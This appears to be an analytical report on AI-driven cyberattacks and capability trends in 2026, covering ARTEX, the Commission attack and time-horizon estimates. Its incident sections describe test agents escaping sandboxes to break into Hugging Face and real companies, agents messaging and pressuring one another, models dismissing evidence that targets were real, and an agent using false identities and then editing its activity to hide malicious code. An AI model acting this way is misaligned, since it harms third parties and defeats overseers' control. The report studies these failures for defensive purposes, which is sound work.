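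Attackers were using ARTEX within weeks. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that the developer, a Chinese security engineer, denied responsibility for any crimes and removed ARTEX from the code-sharing site GitHub in October. By then, others had copied it and a commercial version was available.

The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints the text, which lists ten affected sectors, from energy to legal services, and describes two campaigns. In one, attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service led to attempts to sign in to more than 2,250 connected customer accounts. The FBI doesn't say how many succeeded.

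Headlines focused on the FBI's statement that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The alert footnotes this figure, so it probably comes from outside research rather than the FBI's own investigations, and it describes the fastest cases. GPT-6.2 Astra's best time on Zero Energy was over five hours, but ARTEX's fastest victims were probably much easier targets, so the difference in times doesn't show that ARTEX is the better attacker.

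In a second notice, on 5 December, the FBI broadened its warning to agent frameworks in general. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the bureau wants organisations to contain such attacks automatically but require a person to approve payments. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks, and the FBI's notice includes no victims' names or incident count. "Largely automated" therefore seems to mean roughly what it meant in 2025, with people making the main decisions and agents carrying out most of the steps in between.

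It is hard to tell how many people use ARTEX for attacks. The FBI's November alert cites researchers who had found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet. ThreatRoundup gives a later count of 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the tool, so the withdrawal didn't stop it spreading. The larger figure includes every panel seen between June and late November, while the smaller one appears to be a snapshot, so the two don't show a fivefold rise in a few weeks. Some panels also belong to researchers and legitimate testers, and others can't be counted because they are behind firewalls.

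The FBI issued its first alert during a series of seemingly unrelated failures, including a Microsoft 365 outage, a nationwide halt to US flights and problems at large banks. Stanton (2026) found in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had not connected any of these failures with ARTEX.

### The attack on the European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, is the best-known victim that reports link to ARTEX. In *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, Martin (2026) separates what the Commission has confirmed from what the news outlet POLITICO reported.

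Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that staff had detected the first signs of an attack on 22 October and that the attack involved a publicly available AI tool. The Commission took several services offline as a precaution and notified the people affected. Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. The investigation was still open on 19 November.

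Regnier did not name the tool. POLITICO reported that CERT-EU, the EU's cyber security service, had identified it as ARTEX. POLITICO also reported that personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, were disrupted for more than ten days. No named official confirms either point in Martin's account. If the ten days are right, the Commission's precautionary shutdown may explain part of them.

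Even the confirmed facts give little evidence of how capable the agents were. Regnier called the incident an "AI-generated cyber campaign", which could describe an agent that planned and carried out the whole attack or one that only searched for a way in. The Commission hasn't published how the attackers entered or how far they got. It had disclosed two other cyber incidents earlier in the year, and officials have not linked the three.

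### What the NCSC saw in Britain

The NCSC reported a "marked rise" in attacks using AI agents. According to Martin, organisations in several sectors had told the agency about incidents, and ARTEX was the most prominent of the six frameworks it named. Attackers ran the frameworks with cheap open-weight models or access bought from illegal resellers.

The agents had an advantage even against familiar weaknesses because they searched exhaustively, learned from failed attempts and did not tire. A human attacker might never check an obscure server at Marlow Pumps where someone had left an access key years earlier, but the NCSC warned that an agent could find such a key in minutes. It added that standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

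In *FBI ARTEX Alert*, Todd draws a similar lesson from the American cases, in which attackers were often "logging in, not breaking in". Suppose a contractor that maintains Marlow's payroll software has a permanent account on Marlow's network. An intruder with the contractor's password doesn't need an exploit, and the first thing Marlow's systems record is an ordinary sign-in.

The NCSC also found the frameworks noisy and therefore easy to detect, which fits the weak evasion scores in Irregular's tests. But a noisy attack can still succeed against a company where nobody reads the alerts, so incidents can rise sharply even when attackers make little effort to hide. The NCSC warned that future frameworks might be quieter if their makers prioritise stealth.

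### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 known flaws. Some of the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face in search of answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

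On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. These credentials gave the agents access to ordinary accounts. The next day, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on its servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They ran code on dozens of machines, took a limited amount of private data, and obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data into a public dataset.

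The agents had plenty of evidence that the target was real, and some acknowledged it. One noted in its reasoning that the group was attacking a third party with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized". Agents that were supposed to work separately had also found a way to exchange messages and influenced one another. When one hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

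The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating. They kept attacking because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it, but OpenAI's version didn't.

Hugging Face's security team, helped by its own AI agents, detected and contained the intrusion, and the company announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, and its investigators linked it to Hugging Face a day later. An OpenAI team had seen an agent with forbidden internet access as early as late May, but the people who led the response to an outage in early July didn't realise how serious the problem was.

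OpenAI judged the models' behaviour misaligned and called the incident a "warning shot". In its first public account (OpenAI, 2026), the company also treated the break-in as evidence that abilities measured in tests carry over to real systems, including those whose source code the models can't see.

The Hugging Face break-in meets the strict definition of autonomous intrusion because no person chose the company as a target or directed any step. The company had active defenders. They didn't keep the agents out or stop them from getting administrator-level access, but they ended the intrusion within days.

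But the result may not apply to every company. Many agents pooled their discoveries, and the ones that did most of the damage used an unusually large amount of computing. Hugging Face also exists to accept and process files from strangers, which gives an attacker far more opportunities than Marlow's website would.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents, and the company disclosed a fourth in September. In each case, Claude was told to attack a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

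| Model | What it reached | Did it recognise that the target was real? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | A real company with the same name as the fictional one. It took credentials, accessed several hundred rows of live data and deleted records. | Yes, in all four runs, but it continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Fifteen outside systems that installed its malicious software package, and then a security company's live database | It raised the possibility, then dismissed it |
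| Internal research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Eventually, and it then stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Third-party systems, after it couldn't abort its task | Anthropic had not yet examined this in depth |

Opus 4.7 assumed the real company must be part of the exercise and almost never questioned this. When Anthropic later replayed parts of the record with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model was much less likely to continue.

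Mythos 5 had the most evidence that it was on the real internet and did the most to explain that evidence away. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be unacceptable. It then decided that the internet it could see was an elaborate fake, partly because the calendar showed 2026. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it assumed they were part of the exercise.

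Anthropic tested how sincere this belief was. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately, and they judged 79% of it to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way. In another experiment, Anthropic strengthened the evidence just as the model was about to commit to publishing the package. Mythos 5 became far more likely to write that the system might be real, but no less likely to carry on. Only an outright statement that it was dealing with the public internet reliably stopped it from publishing the package by the original route.

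These experiments changed Anthropic's assessment. In July, it had described the cases as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It was also less reassured by the research model that had stopped, because that model continued the attack in most replays from the same record.

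Anthropic still considers the misbehaviour narrow. The models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence. METR is investigating the cases independently.

How long the models worked may be the most informative detail for judging their capability. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of activity. Mythos 5 spent most of its run failing to register the accounts it needed, but kept looking for alternatives until it succeeded. The intrusions mostly required little skill, and in July Anthropic said that Claude hadn't found or exploited any complex vulnerabilities.

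### AISI's incident and the cases at Meta and Google

AISI had its own case in the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber range exercise with seven models. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

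Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included at least one such action, compared with one of Sol's 35. These rates are rough because the runs affected one another. One agent left behind public messages and working accounts, which later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the people who ran the project, created several false identities, and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. After someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

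AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and shut down every run within an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI found no harm from it. It couldn't establish when the agents understood that they were acting on real people, and described the evidence as mixed. Errors in the instructions had led some agents to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution, but others misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI accepted that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour, but judged the deception new and more severe than it had expected.

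This is some of the only evidence about whether models can break in by fooling people. The attempts failed, but they targeted very few people. At least one was a maintainer used to reading strangers' code with suspicion, and a busy clerk at Marlow might be easier to persuade. AISI noted that several attempts nearly succeeded and failed because someone was alert.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

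### How the intruders got in

The table compares the cases with enough published detail. "Hardness" is mostly inferred from the methods that worked, since few victims have described their defences.

| Case | Human role | Initial access | Hardness of target | Detection | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Chose targets and approved the main steps | Flaws that Claude found in the targets' systems | Large companies and agencies, defences unknown | Anthropic noticed the misuse of Claude | Data theft in a handful of intrusions |
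| ARTEX campaigns, 2026 | Choose targets and supervise | Often accounts or connections that victims already trusted | Varied, often missing basic protections | Noisy and easy to detect where someone is watching | Data on about 67,000 people in South Korea, among others |
| European Commission, October 2026 | Not published | Not published | Government body, defences unknown | First signs on 22 October | Services offline, reportedly for over ten days |
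| Hugging Face, July 2026 | None in choosing the target or the steps | Exposed credentials, then unknown flaws | Live platform with a security team | Hugging Face's staff and AI agents | Deep access to servers, limited private data taken |
| Anthropic's first three cases | None in choosing the real targets | Mostly weak passwords and exposed access points, and in one case a malicious package | Apparently weak | Anthropic's later review | Credentials and data taken, some records deleted |
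| AISI, July 2026 | None in choosing the real targets | Attempts to deceive people, which failed | Project with human code review | A maintainer, then AISI's monitoring | None found |

Most of the successful break-ins with a published method relied on exposed credentials, weak passwords or existing trust. Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems through flaws in a supplier's software, which took a little more skill.

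Easy methods are often enough for an attacker who will accept any victim. The internal research model at Anthropic scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one. That success rate is too low for an attacker with a specific target, such as someone who wants Marlow's drawings.

At Hugging Face, though, exposed credentials gave the agents access only to ordinary accounts, and they used previously unknown flaws they had found to get further. In the campaign that Ezra and Zhang described, agents wrote exploits for newly disclosed flaws. These cases show that agents have used advanced methods on real targets when they needed to. However, none of the published cases involves a victim known to be fully patched, tightly configured and closely monitored.

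The cases also partly support the NCSC's emphasis on basic precautions. Removing an exposed key would have blocked several of these attacks at the start. It might only have delayed the attack on Hugging Face, since those agents had already shown they could find new flaws.

### Which break-ins become public

Someone has to notice a break-in, recognise that AI was involved and then disclose it. Each of these steps distorts the record.

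Victims are more likely to notice noisy attacks than quiet ones. Suppose agents carry out 100 noisy intrusions and 100 quiet ones, and victims notice 60% of the noisy ones but only 5% of the quiet ones. Investigators would know of 65 intrusions, 60 of them noisy, and might conclude that 92% of AI attacks are noisy when the real share is half. The NCSC's observation is useful, but it can describe only the attacks the NCSC knew about.

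Anthropic's first three cases, which the victims hadn't noticed, became public because the company had a complete record of what its models did. Victims of criminal break-ins have no comparable record to search. Even with this record, Anthropic's first search missed the Opus 4.6 case from January. A later search of about 481 million records found no further cases of similar severity.

It is also difficult to tell whether an attacker used AI, because the rapid commands a victim sees could come from an ordinary script. The FBI has published technical traces of ARTEX, so investigators may find it more often than a private framework that nobody has studied. AI companies can see misuse of models they run themselves, which is how Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign, but they can't see attackers running open-weight models on their own computers. As open-weight models improve, AI companies may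 see a shrinking share of attacks even while the total grows.

The people who disclose an incident have reasons to make it sound larger or smaller. An AI company can benefit from a story that makes its models look powerful, and Anthropic's 2025 report recommended AI for defence. But such a story also exposes poor security and invites regulation. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack* argues that the reputational risk "cuts both ways" and that a company wouldn't invent such an incident to look good. Anthropic changed its verdict between July and September, which suggests that even voluntary early accounts can be too favourable to the models.

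Victims may prefer to say little. The Commission confirmed the attack only after POLITICO had reported it, and said it had kept quiet because publicity could weaken its defences. A victim might also exaggerate the role of AI, because a break-in by a new kind of attacker is less embarrassing than one that used a stolen password. Security companies' reports are useful for finding cases, but they need confirmation from a victim, an AI company or a government agency because these companies sell protection against the attacks they describe.

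Most accounts also leave out the failures. Anthropic's 2025 report is unusual in giving both the number of targets, 30, and a rough number of successes, a "handful". If a handful means three to six, the campaign succeeded against 10–20% of its targets. The FBI and the NCSC have published no such figures for 2026. A rise in successful attacks could therefore mean that agents have become better at breaking in, or that attackers are using them against many more organisations.

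## How fast capability is growing

A rise in real break-ins could come from better agents or more active attackers, so researchers estimate the rate of progress from controlled tests. Their usual measure is the cyber time horizon, the length of hacking task that a model can complete. METR developed the method for software engineering, and *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied it to hacking.

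### How to calculate a horizon

Researchers first work out how long each task takes a human expert, either by timing people or by asking experts for an estimate. They then give the tasks to a model and record which ones it completes. Models usually do better on short tasks than on long ones, so the researchers fit a curve that falls from near 100% to near 0% as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h50 − log₂ t)))

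Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, and t is the time the task takes an expert. The 50% horizon, h50, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The slope, b, sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, lengthening a task from one hour to two has the same effect on the odds as lengthening it from ten hours to twenty.

If a model has a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours and a slope of 0.7, its 80% horizon is the task length t at which p = 0.8. The exponential term must then equal 0.25, so 0.7 × (log₂ 3.2 − log₂ t) = 1.386. Dividing by 0.7 gives 1.98, so t is 3.2 hours halved 1.98 times, or about 49 minutes.

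| Time the task takes an expert | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 93% |
| 49 minutes | 80% |
| 3.2 hours | 50% |
| 12 hours | 21% |
| 20 hours | 14% |

A headline could accurately give this model's horizon as 3.2 hours (at 50% reliability) or 49 minutes (at 80%). At 99% reliability, it would be only two minutes. If the slope, b, were 1.4, the 50% horizon would still be 3.2 hours, but the 80% horizon would rise to about 1.6 hours.

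Peters explains that the formula comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. In an exam, the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the student's ability and the question's difficulty. METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes people. This is an approximation, because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

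Researchers estimate the growth rate by plotting the best models' horizons against their release dates and fitting an exponential curve. This is equivalent to fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. The slope of that line determines the doubling time, the time the horizon takes to double.

### The published growth rates

Peters combined five collections of tasks, from terminal commands that take about a second to contest problems that take a day. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and horizons had doubled about every five months. Peters ran each model only once on each task, so luck could easily have affected results such as o4-mini's slight lead over the larger o3.

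Peters later wrote that this line of work led to the creation of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit. In 2026, Lyptus published a study that used 291 tasks and involved ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Its benchmarks include flaws in real software as well as contest puzzles (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 452*). GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 3.2 hours.

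AISI used its own private tasks, so its estimates are a more independent check. The table converts each doubling time into annual growth.

| Estimate | Models covered | Chance of success | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | Since 2019 | 50% | About 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
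| AISI, November 2025 | Not stated | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |

A few months' difference in doubling time soon becomes a large difference in capability. Over two years, a doubling time of 8 months gives 8-fold growth, while 4.7 months gives 34-fold.

Peters and Lyptus both started with GPT-2, from 2019, but Peters found a doubling time of about 5 months and Lyptus found 9.8. The difference comes mostly from their estimates of how capable the earliest models were. Extending Peters's trend back from six minutes gives GPT-2 a horizon of about 0.03 seconds, while the Lyptus trend starts at 30 seconds, a thousand times longer. No hacking task takes a person 0.03 seconds, so the early end of Peters's line isn't a meaningful measurement. The estimates that start in 2024 are a better guide to current progress and are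 closer to each other.

The horizons themselves aren't comparable between studies. Going from Peters's six minutes to Lyptus's 3.1 hours in eight months would be 31-fold growth, but a five-month doubling time implies only about threefold. Most of the difference must come from the tests. Peters let models use their tools at most 25 times on the hardest puzzles, whereas Lyptus gave them two million tokens.

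AISI's estimate fell from 8 months to 4.7 in three months, partly because models improved. The start date may also have contributed. The February estimate begins in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If the November estimate included older, slower progress, that alone would have made it longer, as it did for Lyptus.

Two models that AISI tested after February, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above even the faster trend. In May, AISI couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of even faster growth. Lyptus had already found that the two newest models it tested were above both of its trend lines. Because the newest models keep landing above the trend lines, the fitted doubling times are probably too long for the current period, but a few models aren't enough to establish new ones.

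### How much the weak points matter

AISI's shortage of long tasks has little effect on the 4.7-month estimate, because the models used to calculate it had much shorter horizons, and AISI has plenty of tasks of those lengths. The shortage matters a lot for the newest models. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more, but a model that could solve only 61% of tasks that long would still have a 5% chance of solving six chosen at random. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon could therefore be shorter than eight hours or much longer.

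Near-perfect scores also make the horizon hard to estimate. Researchers estimate it from where a model starts to fail, and a model that completes nearly every task provides few failures to work from. The longest task takes about 12 hours, and any horizon well beyond that would fit the results almost equally well. The lower limit on the newest models' horizons is therefore much firmer than the upper limit.

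For most of its tasks, AISI relied on experts' estimates of how long the task takes. If every estimate were twice the true time, every horizon would also be twice too long, but the doubling time wouldn't change. The rate is wrong only if the errors differ between short and long tasks, and even a large difference would change it modestly. If the estimates were accurate at six minutes but twice the true time at ten hours, the 4.7-month doubling time would really be about 5.5 months.

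The horizons can also depend on who is timed. Peters's six-minute horizon was about a tenth of the one METR had found in software engineering. One likely reason is that the times for the hardest hacking tasks came from elite contest teams, while METR timed professional developers it had hired. A task that takes an ordinary expert five hours looks much shorter if the only recorded time comes from the world's fastest team.

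Each trend also depends on only a few models, since most models are never the best of their time. When AISI left out one model at a time from the February estimate, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the estimate. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks since late 2024. The agreement is fairly reassuring because those tasks measure a different skill.

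The most serious weakness is AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, because it affects both the horizons and the growth rate. AISI chose the limit deliberately. Without it, success rates in May were too high for AISI to calculate horizons.

### What larger token budgets change

Until late 2025, giving a model more tokens rarely helped much, because it tended to lose track of its work or get stuck. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests run with Irregular in March 2026, in which recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

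In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so each adds about five points. Getting from 30% to 35% would take another 50 million tokens, and getting to 40% another 100 million after that.

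The extra tokens were still cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Unlike an intruder who wants one company's drawings, testers have a good reason to set a lower limit, because they have to pay for runs across many tasks, models and repeat attempts.

Lyptus reran GPT-5.3 Codex with a budget of 10 million tokens instead of 2 million, and the model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the recent doubling time of 5.7 months that Lyptus estimated, it would normally take ten months of new model releases to get the same increase.

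AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, has the newest estimates. At the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure extrapolates the fitted curve beyond the 12-hour task that AISI described in May as its longest. No post on AISI's blog list up to late October announces a newer horizon, so the trend does not include the two Astra models that later beat Zero Energy.

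AISI also found that agents need more tokens for longer tasks: thousands for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. A fixed token limit therefore tends to cut off the longest tasks first. No model AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. But there are large exceptions. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest puzzles within 2.5 million tokens.

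Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so testing with a low token limit also understates growth. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the slower trend's doubling time were 4.7 months, the faster one's would be about 2.9 months, or 17-fold growth in a year. This calculation is only illustrative, because AISI's 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period and excludes the two models that exceeded that trend.

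The 60% also seems to depend heavily on which models are in the fit. AISI describes one recent model whose horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours with the larger budget. The frontier horizon was about three times as long as that model's with the small budget and three and a half times as long with the large one. A trend based only on that model and the frontier would be just 14% or so steeper with the larger budget, so much of the 60% probably comes from other models that gained less from the extra tokens.

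AISI found that more tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. But on a set of healthcare tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. An agent gets little feedback on whether it has stayed hidden, so larger budgets may improve exploitation much more than stealth.

Performance also depends on how an agent divides its token budget, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that the best division varies by task. An agent can make one long attempt, which lets it correct mistakes, or several short ones, of which only one has to succeed. Separate attempts suit puzzles better than monitored networks, where each attempt could alert the defenders.

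### How far behind open-weight models are

Developers can't monitor or ban people who run open-weight models privately. The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is therefore roughly how long defenders have to prepare before attackers can use the same abilities without those controls.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lower figure comes from self-contained tasks, where GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it. On simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. On The Last Ones, one of these networks, it matched the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

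AISI is less confident in the result on networks, because it has far fewer networks than puzzles. A longer lag on networks would still make sense if open-weight developers have caught up faster on individual skills than on carrying out a long attack. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

Other estimates are similar. Lyptus found that GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of cyber ability and found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. The October figure doesn't prove that the gap had widened since July, because Epoch AI and AISI used different tests.

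Open-weight models lag less in general capability than in hacking. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of overall capability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. Applying these general figures to hacking would probably underestimate how long open-weight models will take to catch up.

Kimi K3, an earlier model from the same Chinese company, Moonshot AI, shows how much the answer depends on the test. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, assessed it jointly in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concluded that it performed "significantly below" the most recent closed models with strong cyber abilities. The Decoder reports that it did better than GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits.

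*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives the assessment's results on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times in ten. Although Kimi K3 was far behind in average progress, its first success came about three months after AISI first reported a model finishing the attack, in April.

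One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so 10% is only a rough estimate. The result does show that an open-weight model can sometimes take over a weakly defended network without help, which may be enough for an attacker who can make many attempts.

Some open-weight models make such attempts very cheap. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on one of its networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. But repeated runs only help if the model can sometimes succeed, and DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far on The Last Ones as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't among the best models even when it was released.

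When capability doubles faster, the same lag in months means a larger gap in capability. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a model four months behind has about 55% of the leading model's horizon, and a model seven months behind has about 36%. If the doubling time fell to three months, an open-weight model seven months behind would have only 20%.

AISI was testing GPT-6 Astra by September 2026. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, one would match it between January and April 2027. A lag closer to 7 months seems more likely for attacks on whole networks. AISI warned that its July result didn't predict whether open-weight developers would reproduce the large jumps closed models had made since April.

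### Why a horizon gives no date for defended networks

Extending the trend to the estimated time a human team would need to break into a well-defended company is a poor way to predict when AI could do it.

AISI limits every horizon to tasks similar to those in its suite. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on such tasks if they take experts 16 minutes. Human time is a reasonable measure of a puzzle's difficulty, which comes from the work itself. An attack on a defended network differs from the tasks in the suite because its difficulty also depends on who is watching and how quickly they respond. A two-hour attack on Marlow that a good security team is monitoring could be harder than a 20-hour attack that nobody monitors.

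Horizons are only a rough guide even for undefended networks. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours. If the slope is 0.7, as in the worked example, AISI's 2-hour horizon implies that the best models finish it 28% of the time, while its 14-hour horizon implies 74%. GPT-5.5 finished 3 attempts in 10, and the later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 in 10. Both results fall within the predicted range, but the range is too wide to be much use for planning.

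Results on other long attacks match the puzzle results less closely. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that GPT-5.3-Codex was strong on individual tasks but completed none of the company's long scenarios. Its performance fell when a task required prolonged coordination or decisions under time pressure. Lyptus estimated the same model's time horizon at 3.1 hours, or 10.5 hours with more tokens.

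Success on a particular network can also change much faster than the average trend predicts. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, to 11 out of 11 with GPT-6 Astra, which was available for testing by September. On the average trend, the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, and with a slope of 0.7, each doubling roughly doubles the odds of success on any given task. Going from a 5% chance to a 95% chance multiplies the odds by 361, which would take 8.4 doublings, or more than three years. Even with a slope of 1.4, it would take about 20 months.

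The fitted curve averages over many tasks, but each network has its own obstacles. A model that can't get past one of them may fail every time, while a slightly better model that gets past it may succeed nearly every time. A defended network could therefore resist every model for years or be breached by the next release, and either outcome would be consistent with the trend.

Real networks will also change while the models improve. Test tasks have to stay the same so that testers can compare models, but a company installs patches, removes old accounts and may start using AI to read its alerts. A model's time horizon could therefore double while its chance of breaking into that company's network falls.

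Peters argues that horizons are useful mainly because they are easy to understand, and doesn't treat them as final judgments of risk. A policymaker can grasp what it means for a model to complete a six-minute hacking task half the time. To estimate when models will be able to break into defended networks, testers would need to run several generations of models against the same networks and count how often each reached its goal before someone stopped it. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its tests.

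## Official risk ratings, assessments and forecasts

A time horizon isn't enough to decide whether a company should release a new model or how urgently a government should prepare for attacks. Developers therefore rate their models against thresholds they set in advance, and governments publish judgements about what attackers will probably do.

### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

OpenAI first published its thresholds in December 2023, in its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model rates "High" for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do this by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful to attackers.

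OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions for the top rating, "Critical". A model needs to meet only one of them:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity level and write working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems", without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a complete, novel attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

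Neither condition includes a number. OpenAI runs benchmarks and expert-led tests, then has to judge whether the results amount to "many" systems and whether those systems were hardened.

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development, and it paused internal work on the model unless that work met stricter security rules. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, so its models went from High to Critical in about seven months.

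OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of known browser-engine flaws on which Claude Mythos Preview had gained full control in 21 of 41 cases. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. On this test, Astra ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's evidence also includes expert-led tests in which Astra exploited a browser and a hardened operating system.

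This is strong evidence of skill, but only on a narrow range of software, and the condition requires success in "many" critical systems. The same model also solved nothing in the top category of Irregular's tests. OpenAI therefore had to judge how far the model's results would generalise. Rating a model too high seems the safer mistake, because wrongly rating it Critical only delays its release and makes OpenAI refuse some legitimate work, while wrongly rating it High would leave a dangerous model under weaker controls.

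OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its findings that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both meet the Critical threshold and were the most capable models OpenAI had released for cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra was already rated Critical, so OpenAI could hardly have rated its more capable successor lower. Sol's rating is more informative because Sol is OpenAI's cheaper line, and it reached Critical 11 weeks after the company first gave any model that rating.

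According to Thesis9, AISI's result on Zero Energy, published two weeks later, supports the condition about complete attacks. The models' head start on that network weakens this support somewhat. The result provides little evidence about the condition on exploits, which concerns many real systems. It also doesn't support GPT-6.2 Sol's rating, because AISI tested only one Sol model, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed.

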